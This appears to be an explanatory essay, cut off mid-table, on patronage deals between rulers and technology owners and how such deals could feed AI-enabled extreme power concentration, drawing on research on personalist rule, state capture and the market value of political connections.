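# Patronage deals between rulers and technology owners, and control of advanced AI

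## Personalist rule, favoured firms and advanced AI

In a patronage deal, a ruler and the owner of a firm exchange favours on the basis of their relationship rather than under a rule open to every firm. The ruler might give a licence, a contract, protection from competitors or immunity from prosecution. The owner might give money, friendly news coverage or technical skill. Such deals are old and common, and many do little more than enrich a few people at others' expense. They matter for artificial intelligence (AI) because the firms that build it need a lot from governments, and because AI may come to do work for which rulers have always needed large numbers of people.

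In a hypothetical, unwritten patronage deal, the president of a middle-sized country gives a company called Tern Computing the only licence to run AI systems for the government, plus cheap electricity from the state utility. The tax office drops an audit of the company. In return, Tern's founder has a newspaper stop reporting on the president's family and lends engineers to the interior ministry to build software that tracks protesters.

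The president here is the ruler, meaning the head of a government, elected or not, who can grant or withhold favours. The founder is the owner, meaning the person or small group who controls a firm, whatever share of it they hold. Tern's founder has a fifth of the shares but most of the votes. Tern is a connected firm, one with a personal, family or financial tie to the ruler or the ruler's circle, because the president's son-in-law sits on its board. The newspaper and Tern belong to the same business group, a set of legally separate firms under one controlling family or owner. This is useful to both the ruler and the owner because one firm can receive a favour while another gives something in return.

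Suppose parliament had instead passed a law entitling every data-centre operator that meets a published standard to electricity at the same price. This would be a general law, meaning that every qualifying firm has the same right and no official can grant it as a favour. The president would then have no cheap electricity to offer the founder, who would have no reason to give anything in return.

### How personal a ruler's power is

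Tern's president might answer to a party that can replace its leader, or to nobody. Under personalist rule, one leader, rather than a party, army or legislature, decides appointments, policy and the use of force. In *The Personalist Penalty*, Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu (2025) contrast the personal dictatorships of Mobutu Sese Seko in Zaire and Saddam Hussein in Iraq with Mexico and Singapore under their long-ruling parties, where organisations outlasted and constrained the leader. The difference matters to owners because organised ruling parties and elected legislatures deter autocrats from seizing the property of well-connected people, and these checks are weak or missing under personalist rule.

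The best-known measure of personalism comes from *How Dictatorships Work* (2018), by the political scientists Barbara Geddes, Joseph Wright and Erica Frantz. They define personalism as the extent of a dictator's "personal discretion and control over the key levers of power". Their data build on the *Autocratic Regime Data Set*, which covers more than 200 regimes in 122 countries between 1946 and 2010. For each country and year, they recorded eight things about the leader. Escribà-Folch and Timoneda sort these into two groups in *Personalism in Dictatorships*.

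| Party and government | Security forces |
|---|---|
| Access to office depends on personal loyalty to the leader | The leader personally controls the security apparatus |
| The leader created a new support party after seizing power | The leader promotes loyal officers, or officers from the leader's own group, or forces others to retire |
| The leader controls appointments to the party's executive committee | The leader creates a paramilitary unit, presidential guard or other loyal force |
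| That committee does not exist, or merely approves the leader's decisions | The leader imprisons or kills officers from other groups without a fair trial |

A statistical model turns the eight observations into a score between 0 and 1. Examiners use the same kind of model to infer a pupil's ability from right and wrong answers.

Geddes had earlier put each regime in a single category (military, party-based or personalist) for its whole duration. The political scientist Milan Svolik objected that these categories overlap and make it hard to say when a party dictatorship has become a personal one. A score that can change from year to year avoids the problem. In *The latent characteristics that structure autocratic rule*, Wright also found that personalism varies separately from party dominance and military rule, so a country can have both a strong party apparatus and an increasingly unconstrained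 leader.

Escribà-Folch and Timoneda show that, on average, the score climbs quickly in a dictator's first years and more slowly after about twenty. New dictators concentrate more on the army than on the party, though their control over both grows in parallel during those first twenty years. The later part of the curve needs some care because the average leader in the data lasts less than nine years, so those still in power after twenty presumably ruled in ways that helped them survive. Leaders are constrained mainly by the threat that allies will stage a coup. Divided allies constrain a leader less, because the leader can bargain with each of them separately and offer less for their support. Oil income also helps a leader, by providing independent money to pay supporters without sharing power. A rich firm that depends on the ruler could plausibly serve the same purpose, but the evidence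 covers oil.

Elected leaders can also become more personalist. *Personalism in Democracies* (Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright, 2021) presents a separate index for democracies from 1991 to 2020. The index leaves out the security forces because elected leaders seldom create private ones and bargain mostly with their own parties. Eight of its ten indicators describe the leader's life before winning office: whether the leader founded the party, how long they had belonged to it, which local, national and internal party posts they had held, and whether they had ever held office as an independent. The other two use expert judgements of how far the party serves one person's will and how far the government portrays its leader as extraordinary.

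The index uses a leader's past because an index that counted attacks on judges as personalism could not then help predict those attacks. The two most informative signs are whether the leader founded the party and how long the leader had been in an established party. By this measure, personalism in democracies has risen, and higher scores are associated with a higher chance of democratic erosion. But the index does not measure how leaders treat firms, so it cannot show that high-scoring leaders strike more patronage deals.

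In Hungary, this process took place within one party. According to CNAS's *Democracy under Threat* (2023), a report from a Washington think tank, Viktor Orbán lost office in 2002 and spent the next eight years changing the rules of his party, Fidesz, until he controlled the choice of local party leaders, all parliamentary candidates and the head of the parliamentary group. After he returned as prime minister in 2010, that control and a constitutional majority let him weaken the Constitutional Court, the election commission and the independent media. In democracies, the process may also affect the security forces. Frantz said in Democracy Paradox's interview *Erica Frantz Says Personality Parties are Democracies’ Latest Threat* (2026) that Donald Trump's efforts to purge the US military resembled, to some degree, what she would expect more in an autocracy.

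### State capture and industry capture

When a ruler and an owner trade favours, either may be in charge. Two similar-sounding terms describe these opposite cases.

State capture means that firms shape laws and decisions to their own advantage, for example by bribing officials to rewrite a building code. Hellman, Jones and Kaufmann used the term in *Seize the state, seize the day* (2000) for firms in post-communist countries that privately paid politicians and officials to influence the content of rules. They distinguished it from administrative corruption, in which a firm pays to bend the way officials apply an existing rule (such as a bribe to pass a building inspection), and from influence, in which a firm shapes the rules without paying.

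Their evidence came from a 1999 survey by the World Bank and the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development. Interviewers met managers or owners face to face at 3,619 firms in 22 countries (Hellman, Jones and Kaufmann 2002, *Far From Home*). Few managers will admit to a crime, so interviewers asked about "firms like yours". Managers also said how much private payments to legislators, the executive, courts, the central bank and political parties had affected their own business.

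*State Capture in Transition*, Hellman and Kaufmann's later statement to a South African public inquiry, gives the main results. In countries with a lot of capture, capturing firms grew more than twice as fast as other firms and were more than five times as likely to report that their property rights had become safer. In countries with little capture, capturing firms gained few advantages. Yet firms as a whole grew less than half as fast in high-capture countries as in low-capture ones. These are comparisons, not experiments, and fast-growing firms may simply have had more money for bribes. Still, the fact that capturing firms gained so little in low-capture countries suggests that the benefit of capture depended on the political setting as well as the kind of firm.

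The survey's capture measure can also miss political favours. Belarus and Uzbekistan scored lowest on it, at 2 per cent each, and both had presidents who tolerated very little opposition. Firms there may have been unable to buy laws because the presidents did not sell them, which would not necessarily mean that business was free of political favours.

In industry capture, a ruler decides who may operate in an industry and takes a share of the profits. The term comes from an economic model in *All The President’s Money* (Kondor and Ujhelyi, 2024), which is meant to describe leaders such as Vladimir Putin. The paper quotes an account in which oligarchs under Putin shared profits with the state and Kremlin officeholders "in return for a license to do business". The leader holds the bargaining power. The word "oligarch" can mean either an owner rich enough to affect national politics or, as in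 industry capture, an owner enriched by a deal with the ruler.

Scholars have since used "state capture" more loosely. Kaufmann (2024), in *State Capture Matters*, notes that many now count state leaders and parties among the captors, and that powerful people inside and outside government often collude. That describes many real cases fairly, but the narrower sense makes it easier to see whether the firm or the ruler is gaining control of the state's AI. If Tern's founder can dictate the country's AI law, the founder is on the way to having that control, but if the president can cancel Tern's licence tomorrow, the president is on the way to having it.

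### What advanced AI needs

Advanced AI means AI that matches or exceeds skilled people across most intellectual work, including work that governments and armies need. Building and running it takes specialised chips, data centres, a great deal of electricity, and expert staff.

A handful of companies dominate the supply of chips and computing capacity. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, report that Nvidia accounted for 83 per cent of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026, that Taiwan's TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the world's most advanced semiconductors, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. Governments have more direct influence over the supply of electricity and workers, because officials approve grid connections and issue visas.

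This concentration makes a deal simpler for a ruler whose territory holds the leading firms, because there are only a few owners to deal with. For some other rulers, it makes a deal nearly useless. Tern's president can supply land, power and a licence but cannot make TSMC deliver chips, so the deal might entrench a government at home without giving anyone much say over the world's most capable systems.

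### What counts as extreme

Stead and Hobbs define extreme AI-driven power concentration as a situation in which AI enables one actor or a small group to acquire power, they use it to severely disempower a majority of people, and the result becomes entrenched, so that it "cannot be meaningfully contested or reversed". The power may be economic, political or military, or it may be control over what people know. Entrenchment is the main difference from ordinary dictatorship, which disempowers millions but has usually ended in a death, a coup, a lost war or an uprising.

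*Extreme power concentration*, a profile by the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, sets a higher bar. Its concern is that a small number of people could make all the important decisions about the future. Seizing one government would not be enough, because no government makes all of those decisions today. No country earns more than a quarter of world GDP, and no company earns as much as 1 per cent. The profile describes three routes to such concentration, which can reinforce one another: using AI to seize institutions (in a coup, for instance), growing so rich that institutions stop mattering, and damaging other people's ability to see what is happening and organise against it. A patronage deal could contribute to all three, because a ruler brings legal authority and armed force while an owner brings AI, money and perhaps a media company.

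80,000 Hours also gives reasons to expect that power will stay spread out. AI that helps to build better AI may produce only a small lead, which competitors can close. Commercial competition may keep capable systems spread among many owners. Most people who are powerful now would lose from extreme concentration of power, so they have good reason to resist it. And a would-be autocrat may not trust AI systems enough to make a regime depend on them.

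*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), a post from the newsletter of the research group Forethought, estimates a roughly 23 per cent chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future, assuming that superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) arrives this century and reliably does what its controllers intend. The two most likely routes are a democratic head of government teaming up with a leading AI company and an autocracy overtaking the democracies in AI. Routes involving a company leader alone add up to only about 8 per cent, mainly because a company has to get past its own government. The 23 per cent figure deserves little weight, since it combines gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are also gut estimates. More weight should go to the reasoning that an alliance with the ruler removes the obstacle most likely to stop an ambitious company.

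### The route as a chain

For a patronage deal to end in extreme power concentration, several things have to happen, and each can fail.

1. **A deal is struck.** The ruler has something that the owner wants and the other way round. A general law may leave the ruler with nothing to sell, or the owner may do well enough without favours.
2. **The deal holds.** No court will enforce a secret bargain. The ruler may take the firm once it becomes valuable, or the owner may hold back the best technology or back a challenger.
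3. **Rivals are shut out.** If other firms, at home or abroad, offer AI that is about as good, the favoured owner controls a business but not the technology.
4. **AI replaces other supporters.** Every ruler has a winning coalition, the supporters they must keep satisfied to stay in power, such as generals, officials, party leaders or voters. While the ruler still needs soldiers to obey and officials to turn up for work, those people can refuse.
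5. **No check intervenes.** Judges, prosecutors, legislators, voters or foreign governments may break up the arrangement before it becomes permanent.

If each step had a 50 per cent chance of happening once the earlier ones had happened, the whole chain would have about a 3 per cent chance of succeeding. If each step had an 80 per cent chance, the whole chain would have about a 33 per cent chance. Nobody knows the true figures, and moderate disagreement about each step leads to very large disagreement about the chance of the whole chain succeeding.

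Analysts also cannot estimate the steps separately, because one fact about a country may affect several of them. Personalist rule is the clearest example. A ruler who has sidelined the courts and the party faces fewer people who could stop a deal with an AI firm, but also fewer who could make the ruler keep it.

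## What rulers and owners exchange, and what the tie is worth

Rulers usually have plenty to offer the owner of a firm. A government can grant the firm licences and contracts, steer loans to it from state banks, rescue it if it is failing, exempt it from a tariff or impose one on its competitors, and tell tax inspectors or prosecutors to leave it alone. *Politics and Finance* (Akey, Gupta and Lewellen, 2025), a review of the research, also lists information about policy, which is valuable to a firm that hears of a decision before its competitors do.

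Bailouts show how far a government's favours can depart from a firm's merits. *Political Connections and Corporate Bailouts* (Faccio, Masulis and McConnell, 2006) studied 450 politically connected firms in 35 countries between 1997 and 2002. Governments were significantly more likely to bail out these firms than similar firms without ties. Among the firms bailed out, the connected ones were in worse financial shape than the others, both at the time and afterwards.

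Owners can give rulers money through campaign donations, bribes or a stake in the business for a relative. They can give jobs to the ruler's allies, like the seat that the president's son-in-law has on Tern's board. Owners of newspapers or television channels can offer friendly coverage. Owners can also do what the ruler wants, for example by refusing to do business with the opposition. In *The Costs of Political Influence*, Desai and Olofsgård (2011) model influence as something a firm gets by giving something in return. A connected firm may receive large favours and still report ordinary profits because the owner has passed much of the gain back to the ruler.

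### Favours that leave records

Bank loans are among the few favours that researchers can observe directly. Khwaja and Mian (2005), in *Do Lenders Favor Politically Connected Firms?*, used central bank records of every corporate loan in Pakistan from 1996 to 2002, covering more than 90,000 firms. They counted a firm as political if a director's full name matched that of one of more than 8,500 candidates in the 1993 and 1997 elections. This method would miss Tern's tie to the president unless the president's son-in-law had run for office. Missing such ties probably makes the estimates too low, because some favoured firms end up in the comparison group.

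Political firms borrowed 45 per cent more than other firms of similar size, industry and location, and their default rates were about 50 per cent higher. They paid roughly the same interest rates, so the favour was getting the money and not having to repay it. According to anecdotal evidence, some borrowers imported defunct machinery at inflated prices and used it as collateral, which left the bank little to seize when they defaulted.

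All of the special treatment came from government banks, where politicians could threaten loan officers with a transfer or reward them with a promotion. To check whether political firms simply wanted bigger loans, Khwaja and Mian looked at firms that borrowed from both government and private banks. Government banks lent more than private banks to firms in general, but the gap was 29 per cent larger for political firms. A firm's credit from government banks also grew when its politician went from losing an election to winning one.

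State banks with an explicit social purpose, such as lending to farmers, showed no political bias, which counts against another possible explanation, that state banks were backing risky projects with social benefits. Khwaja and Mian estimate that the favours cost between 0.3 and 1.9 per cent of GDP a year. The upper figure depends mainly on how badly the borrowers invested the money. These findings are strong evidence of favouritism, but most of the politicians were far less powerful than a head of government, and the bank records do not show what, if anything, they gave in return.

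Szeidl and Szucs (2021), in *Media Capture Through Favor Exchange*, found that the Hungarian government gave large advertising favours to connected media, which in return covered corruption stories in ways that favoured the government. Much of their evidence concerns Lajos Simicska, the former college roommate of Prime Minister Viktor Orbán, whose business group owned newspapers and billboard companies.

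A state lottery or railway may have good commercial reasons to advertise in a particular newspaper. In their 2017 working paper, Szeidl and Szucs therefore compared state advertisers with private ones, which would also follow a newspaper that gained valuable readers. When Simicska's group bought the free newspaper Metropol in 2011, state-owned firms raised its share of their print advertising from 20 to 50 per cent within a month, but private firms did not follow. After Orbán's party won the 2010 election, state-owned firms raised the share of their billboard spending that went to Simicska's companies from 30 to over 80 per cent. Billboards have no editorial line, so a wish to support conservative journalism cannot easily explain the change.

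Simicska and Orbán fell out publicly in February 2015. State-owned firms cut the share of print advertising going to Simicska's two dailies from 60 to 20 per cent, while private advertisers carried on as before. Before the break, Simicska's main political daily, Magyar Nemzet, had reported on government corruption scandals about as rarely as another right-leaning daily. Afterwards, it covered them about as often as the main left-leaning one. The news portal Origo reduced its corruption coverage relative to a similar portal after a group connected to an Orbán ally bought it in 2016.

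An owner who shares the ruler's politics might provide friendly coverage without any bargain. The 2021 paper uses a statistical model to separate this political motive from the financial one, and finds that both mattered. The two can also reinforce each other, because state advertising makes a newspaper more profitable for a pro-government owner and so affects who becomes an owner.

### Pricing a tie from share prices

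Most favours are harder to trace than advertising, and a ruler may grant too many kinds for anyone to add up. But investors have a reason to estimate their total value. If a connected firm's shares fall when the ruler becomes ill, the size of the fall gives a rough estimate of what the tie is worth.

Fisman's *Estimating the Value of Political Connections* (2001) applied this idea to Indonesia under President Suharto. Profits would have been a poor guide to the value of connections, because they did not rise steadily with political dependence. Return on assets averaged 5.0 per cent among the most politically dependent firms and 3.8 per cent among the least dependent, but the second-least dependent group had the highest average, 5.8 per cent.

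Fisman measured closeness with an index from the Castle Group, a Jakarta consulting firm. Its senior consultants had rated the 25 largest business groups from 1 to 5 according to how much their profits depended on political connections. The ratings were subjective, but the consultants advised foreign companies on local partners for a living. The companies of Suharto's children got a 5, as did those of several longtime allies. The 25 groups included 79 firms listed on the Jakarta stock exchange.

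Fisman then searched news reports from 1995 to 1997 for rumours about Suharto's health and found six episodes. For each, he estimated how much further a firm's shares fell for every extra point on the index.

| Rumour | Extra change in share price per index point (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 30 January–1 February 1995 | −0.58 |
| 27 April 1995 | −0.31 |
| 29 April 1996 | −0.24 |
| 4–9 July 1996 | −0.95 |
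| 26 July 1996 | −0.57 |
| 1–3 April 1997 | −0.90 |

Dependent firms did worse in every episode. In early July 1996, for example, a firm rated 5 lost about 3.8 percentage points more than a firm rated 1 (four steps of 0.95 points each).

These falls are much smaller than the full value of the ties, because a rumour only makes a ruler's departure more likely. To get from the rumours to the full value, Fisman needed to know how the penalty grew with the seriousness of the news. He measured seriousness by the fall in the whole Jakarta market, after removing the part that movements in other Asian markets would have predicted. The correlation between this and the penalty was 0.98 across the six episodes. Pooling them gave the following equation:

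Share return = 0.06 − 0.19 × D − 0.32 × M + 0.28 × D × M

Here, D is the firm's dependency rating minus 1, so it runs from 0 to 4, and M is the adjusted market return in per cent. One more point of dependency changes a firm's return by −0.19 + 0.28 × M. If the market falls by an extra 1 per cent, each point of dependency lowers the firm's return by another 0.28 percentage points.

Suharto never died suddenly in office, so Fisman asked investment bankers in Jakarta how far the market would have fallen if he had. The most common answer was 20 per cent. In a fall of that size, each extra point of dependency would have taken about 5.8 percentage points more off a firm's share price. The most dependent firms, four points above the least dependent, would therefore have lost about 23 percentage points more. On this estimate, close to a quarter of the value of the best-connected firms came from their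 ties to Suharto, assuming that the least dependent firms got almost nothing from theirs.

The penalty seems to have been about Suharto rather than dependent firms being more sensitive to bad news in general. Fisman checked the days after Indonesia floated its currency in August 1997, and the days after US shares had fallen by more than 2 per cent. Dependent firms did no worse than others on either set of days.

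The figure of 23 is much less reliable. It depends on the bankers' guess and on applying a pattern from modest market falls to a huge one, which Fisman calls an inference "quite far out of sample". The 0.28 is also imprecise, with a standard error of 0.11. Moving it two standard errors either way, with the rest of the equation unchanged, gives a range of about 6 to 41 percentage points. The estimate could also be too low, because investors may have expected some ties to keep their value under a successor. Suharto's resignation in May 1998 was not a clean test, because it came amid riots and a currency collapse, but the World Bank working paper *Does Democratization Promote Competition?* reports that connected firms lost substantial market share afterwards.

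A ruler's arrival can provide the same kind of test. Ferguson and Voth (2008), in *Betting on Hitler*, examined 751 firms on the Berlin stock exchange. They counted a firm as connected if the firm or its leaders had given money to the Nazi party, Hitler or Hermann Göring, or if one of its directors had helped the party politically, for instance by petitioning the German president to appoint Hitler chancellor. The 115 firms that met this definition were mostly large and made up more than half of the market's value.

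Between November 1932 and January 1933, connected and unconnected shares rose by similar amounts. Hitler became chancellor on 30 January, and from 10 January to 10 March connected shares rose by about 7 per cent while the rest barely moved. Ferguson and Voth put the advantage at 5 to 8 per cent, depending on the method. Most of it came after 10 February, as the government crushed the Communists and won the March election, and investors could see that the government would last. Firms that might supply weapons also did well, but accounting for this did not reduce the advantage of connected firms.

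The donations were tiny by comparison. At a meeting in Göring's residence on 20 February, business leaders set up a campaign fund of 3 million Reichsmarks. The chemicals company IG Farben apparently gave the most, 400,000 Reichsmarks. Ferguson and Voth attribute 86 million Reichsmarks of the later rise in its market value to its Nazi connection, more than 200 times the gift. But the ratio overstates what the gift itself bought, because the calculation applies the average effect of all kinds of Nazi ties to a single firm.

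Indonesia under Suharto and Germany in 1933 are extreme cases. Faccio (2006), in *Politically Connected Firms*, searched 47 countries for firms whose controlling shareholders or top officers had connections to the national parliament or government. Such ties were widespread, and a firm's value rose significantly when it announced a new one. Ties were more common in countries with more corruption or barriers to foreign investment, and less common where rules placed tighter limits on officials' conduct. They were also more common in countries with more transparent systems, possibly because they are easier to find there.

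Higher share prices do not mean that connected firms are better run. In *Differences between Politically Connected and Nonconnected Firms* (2010), Faccio found that connected firms had more debt and larger market shares than nonconnected firms but performed worse on accounting measures. One explanation is that political ties may make managers complacent. Faccio favoured another in Vanderbilt University's *Vanderbilt study shows strong ties between companies and politicians worldwide* (2003), suggesting that poorly performing companies may look to political connections for relief.

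### Ties to the Trump administration

Recent US studies mostly measure political alignment, a weaker tie than a personal relationship with the president. One of the more careful studies concerns enforcement by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets. On 10 March 2025, the SEC took away its enforcement director's authority to open investigations. Staff then had to ask the politically appointed commissioners for permission, and two of the three commissioners in office were Republican appointees.

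*The Market Value of Political Alignment* (Hafeez, Tosun and Eshraghi, 2026) sorted 766 listed firms by their chief executives' political donations. Over the next three days, Republican-leaning firms beat the market by 0.7 per cent on average, worth about $139 million for a firm of average size. Democratic-leaning firms showed no significant loss. The gains were larger for Republican-leaning firms with a higher predicted risk of misconduct, as one would expect if investors anticipated leniency. Republican-leaning firms had lost value in 2009, when the SEC gave its staff this authority under a Democratic president.

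The main test covers the same few days for every firm, so other news that favoured Republican-leaning firms could have contributed to the result. Hafeez and colleagues got similar results when they excluded the industries most exposed to that month's trade disputes, but they accept that they cannot rule out every other cause. And a chief executive who gives to Republicans may have no relationship with the president.

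The gap was larger for the 2024 election. In *How CEO donations drive stock prices*, Koch and Schiereck found that firms with Republican-leaning chief executives did 3.5 percentage points better over five days than those with Democratic-leaning ones. This gap is harder to interpret as the price of favours, because an election also changes the outlook for taxes, energy and regulation. Republican-leaning chief executives may be more likely to run firms that benefit from the new policies, so a gap could appear even if every firm got the same treatment.

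Schabus's *Presidential Power and Shareholder Wealth* comes closer to measuring patronage, though its evidence is from Donald Trump's first term. It examines network ties to Trump from before the 2016 campaign, when few people expected him to become president. Connected firms had significantly higher returns around the election, and firms that later lost their connection to the administration lost value.

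The best evidence on tariff exemptions is also from Trump's first term. The government imposed tariffs on Chinese goods from 2018 and let firms apply for exemptions. Officials approved 14.6 per cent of 7,015 applications, according to Portside's *Firms That Donated to Republican Party Avoided Tariffs in Trump First Term*. In *The Political Economy of Tariff Exemption Grants*, Fotak, Lee and colleagues found that past donations to Republicans made approval more likely and past donations to Democrats made it less likely. They used donations from the 2016 election cycle because, as they explain in ProMarket, nobody expected the tariffs then, so firms could not have been donating in response to them. Donations made no difference in the separate exemption process for steel and aluminium.

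Researchers have less evidence about the 2025 tariffs. ProPublica reported that products appeared on exemption lists without explanation, whereas the first Trump administration had run a formal application process. A lobbyist said of one such product, "It could be corruption, but it could just as easily be incompetence." Without a list of rejected applicants, researchers can't easily compare the firms that got exemptions with those that were refused. The Supreme Court struck down many of these tariffs in February 2026, but the administration introduced others under a different law, again with exemptions.

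### What a high value does not prove

The tariff study also shows how share prices can understate the value of a political favour. According to the study's summary for the Cato Institute, a Washington think tank, shares in firms without strong political connections rose about 2 per cent when the government announced their exemptions, while shares in connected firms showed no significant gain. Investors had probably expected the connected firms to win exemptions, so their share prices already included the favour. The lack of a gain therefore does not show that the exemptions were worthless to them.

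A share price can also reflect a favour that investors expect but the firm never receives. The price rises that Ferguson and Voth found show that investors expected German firms with Nazi ties to be rewarded, but they leave open how many of these firms eventually profited and how the party rewarded them. Loan records and advertising accounts are much better evidence that a favour took place.

A valuable tie does not give an owner power over the ruler. Share-price studies estimate what a firm gains from the tie, which is also what it stands to lose if the ruler ends it. Fisman's index explicitly rated this dependence. An owner with a quarter of a company's value at stake has a strong reason to do as the ruler asks.

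The German donors had little bargaining power once Hitler had consolidated his rule. By the summer of 1933, his government had dissolved every other party, so the donors could no longer threaten to fund a competitor. In Hungary, Simicska lost most of the state advertising after his break with Orbán. Orbán remained prime minister, and other connected investors built up friendly media.

To judge an owner's power, researchers would need to estimate what the ruler would lose if the owner walked away. None of these studies makes that estimate, although the change in Magyar Nemzet's corruption coverage gives some idea of what Orbán lost. In Tern's case, the loss would depend on how long the interior ministry could keep its software running without the company's engineers and how quickly the president could find another supplier.

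## Why neither side can trust the deal, and who ends up in charge

If the president or Tern's founder breaks their bargain, the other cannot go to court, because that would mean admitting to the deal. The founder can hardly sue when the tax office reopens an audit it had dropped as a favour, and the president cannot sue a newspaper for printing a story it had agreed to bury. Even Tern's licence, which has proper paperwork, gives the founder little protection if the president chooses the judges.

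The president may also be tempted to cheat by seizing Tern, and the founder by withholding technology or backing a challenger. The deal lasts only while both expect to gain more from keeping it than from cheating.

### When a ruler gains by keeping the deal

Suppose the deal is worth 10 a year to the president in money, friendly coverage and software, and that seizing Tern would end the cooperation for good. Let d be the weight the president gives to next year compared with this year. At d = 0.9, a benefit of 10 next year counts as 9 today, the same benefit a year later counts as 8.1, and so on. All the future years together are worth d/(1 − d) times the yearly benefit. By the standard arithmetic of repeated games, the president therefore does best to keep the deal as long as:

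One-off gain from seizing the firm ≤ d/(1 − d) × yearly benefit of cooperating

The limit is 90 at d = 0.9 and 15 at d = 0.6. If seizing Tern would gain the president 50, a president with d = 0.9 would leave it alone, and one with d = 0.6 would take it.

The weight, d, depends on the ruler's patience and chance of staying in office. If a president marks down next year's benefits by 5 per cent and has a 5 per cent chance of losing power each year, d is about 0.9. If that chance rises to 37 per cent, d falls to about 0.6. A political crisis can therefore destroy a deal even if nothing about the firm has changed. If a ruler is certain to leave at the end of the year, d is zero, and an owner who sees that coming may want to cheat first.

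If the president expects the benefit to grow by 5 per cent a year, the limit at d = 0.9 rises from 90 to about 172, so a promising firm may be safer than a stagnant one. But this assumes that the growth depends on the owner. If officials could run the firm just as well, the president would still get the growth after seizing it, so the gain from seizing would rise too.

### Whether a secure ruler is easier to trust

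*The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State* (Myerson, 2008) gives a reason to doubt this formula's implication that owners should prefer a ruler who is likely to last. In the paper's model, a leader collects an island's revenue and promises "captains" a share of it for helping to fight off challengers, who arrive at random. A leader who cheats the captains keeps all the revenue, but only until the next challenger arrives and wins.

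Suppose the revenue is 100 a year, the leader discounts the future at 5 per cent a year, and a leader with loyal captains has an even chance of winning each fight. If a challenger comes once every five years on average, Myerson's equations imply that the leader can credibly promise the captains up to 40 a year in total. That limit falls to 25 if a challenger comes once every twenty years, and to about 8 if one comes once a century, because a leader who seldom needs defending loses little by cheating the captains.

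The two results differ because the supporters provide different things. In the first calculation, the president gets a benefit of 10 a year however safe the presidency is, whereas in Myerson's the supporters are what keeps the ruler safe. An owner who supplies revenue or useful software may therefore do well under a secure ruler, while one who mainly helps win elections or prevent coups has reason to worry once the danger has passed.

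Supporters also have more reason to trust a ruler's promises when they can talk to each other. Myerson calls a leader "absolute" if each supporter, or "captain", deals with the leader separately and cannot tell whether the leader has paid the others. An absolute leader who cheats one captain loses only that captain. In a court, where the captains meet, a complaint from one can turn all of them against the leader. The court makes the leader easier to overthrow, but it also lets the leader recruit more supporters because the promises are more credible.

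The same reasoning applies to owners. Suppose five owners each provide a benefit of 10 a year to a ruler with a d of 0.6. The ruler will seize any firm worth more than 15 if only the victim stops cooperating afterwards, but the firm must be worth more than 75 if all five stop. Rulers may still prefer to keep owners apart, since owners who can organise to punish a broken promise can also organise for other purposes.

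### How Porfirian Mexico made its promises believable

Porfirio Díaz, who ruled Mexico from 1876 to 1911, had a severe form of this problem. Earlier governments had defaulted on their debts, so he could not easily borrow in Europe, and he had too few administrators to collect much tax. He needed Mexico's own financiers to invest, and they had good reason to fear that he would take their money.

The economic historian Stephen Haber points out in *The Political Economy of Crony Capitalism* that a government strong enough to protect property is also strong enough to take it. Some countries deal with this by limiting the government. In the United States, for example, Congress, the courts, the states or independent agencies may obstruct a president who wants to break an agreement. A government without such limits can instead protect a chosen few, who will invest as long as their own property is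 safe, whatever happens to everyone else's.

Even favored investors need a reason to believe a ruler's promise not to rob them. *The Politics of Property Rights* (Haber, Razo and Maurer, 2003), one of three books Wasserman reviews in *It's Not Personal ... It's Strictly Business* (2005), offers an explanation for Mexico. In its account, Díaz gave powerful officials and regional bosses a stake in the protected firms, so if he later robbed the investors, he would also be robbing people who could hurt him.

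Banking is the clearest case. The government first gave a private bank, Banamex, almost complete control of federal finances and a monopoly on issuing banknotes in return for a large line of credit. A rival bank with good political connections soon won similar privileges. In 1884, a new commercial code banned banks without a federal charter from issuing notes, which angered powerful state governors, above all Luis Terrazas in Chihuahua. The government backed down and let Terrazas and others stay in banking.

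The General Banking Act of 1897 turned this concession into a system in which each state's governor could grant one bank charter, and the charters went to the governors' political allies. The governors now stood to lose money if the government mistreated the banks. If Díaz had seized the banks, he would have lost the loans and turned the governors against him, so he had much more reason to keep his word.

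The arrangement was stable. According to Maurer's research, only two banks failed with losses to depositors under Díaz. But keeping the bankers' confidence was expensive for other Mexicans. *When the state is untrustworthy* (2004) reports that the government of the 1880s compensated its creditors with special banking privileges and the right to administer federal taxes, and that they earned extremely high returns. The profits came from keeping competitors out, as in the industry capture that Kondor and Ujhelyi model. Mexico's economy nevertheless grew comparatively fast under Díaz, which Razo's *Social Foundations of Limited Dictatorship* attributes to the networks that privately protected investors.

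Haber points out that personal promises of this kind last only as long as the government that made them. Owners therefore want their money back quickly and may avoid long projects. In the civil war that followed Díaz's fall in Mexico, for example, the winning faction closed two-thirds of the banks and took the gold and silver reserves of several important ones.

Yet the next rulers needed investors too, so in the 1920s they rebuilt much of the old system, with some of the same bankers. A new central bank lent generously to leading politicians, including President Plutarco Elías Calles and his brother-in-law, which gave these politicians a reason to leave the banks alone. In manufacturing, a confederation of labour unions took over the governors' role as enforcer. Factory owners got tariff protection, workers got higher wages and job security, and the government got the unions' help in fraudulent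 elections and against armed rebels.

Haber, Razo and Maurer conclude from this that political instability need not stop an economy from growing. Musacchio and Gomez-Galvarriato question whether Mexico's revolution did so little harm, citing later research on how many people died. The theory also fits some industries better than others. Before the revolution, for example, large landowners relied on local political bosses, and the federal government did not enforce their property rights.

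The Mexican enforcers mattered because they had power of their own. Tern's board includes the president's son-in-law, who would lose money if the president seized the company. Haber makes a similar point about Suharto, whose relatives profited from so many Indonesian firms that he had a reason not to seize them. But a president could make up for his son-in-law's loss by finding him another job. Tern's founder would be safer if the army's pension fund owned a third of the company, because the president would then have to justify the seizure to the generals.

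### Two oligarchs and a dictator

Owners in Mexico had to deal with the ruler they already had. In *Dictators and Oligarchs*, Guriev and Sonin (2007) ask what kind of ruler owners would choose if they could, and if nobody else could enforce a promise. Their model has two oligarchs and a dictator. In each period, an oligarch can either produce something or prey on the other oligarch, for example by bribing a judge to award him the other's factory. The following numbers fit the model's assumptions.

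| | The other owner preys | The other owner produces |
|---|---|---|
| **This owner preys** | Both get 2 | This owner gets 4, the other gets 1 |
| **This owner produces** | This owner gets 1, the other gets 4 | Both get 3 |

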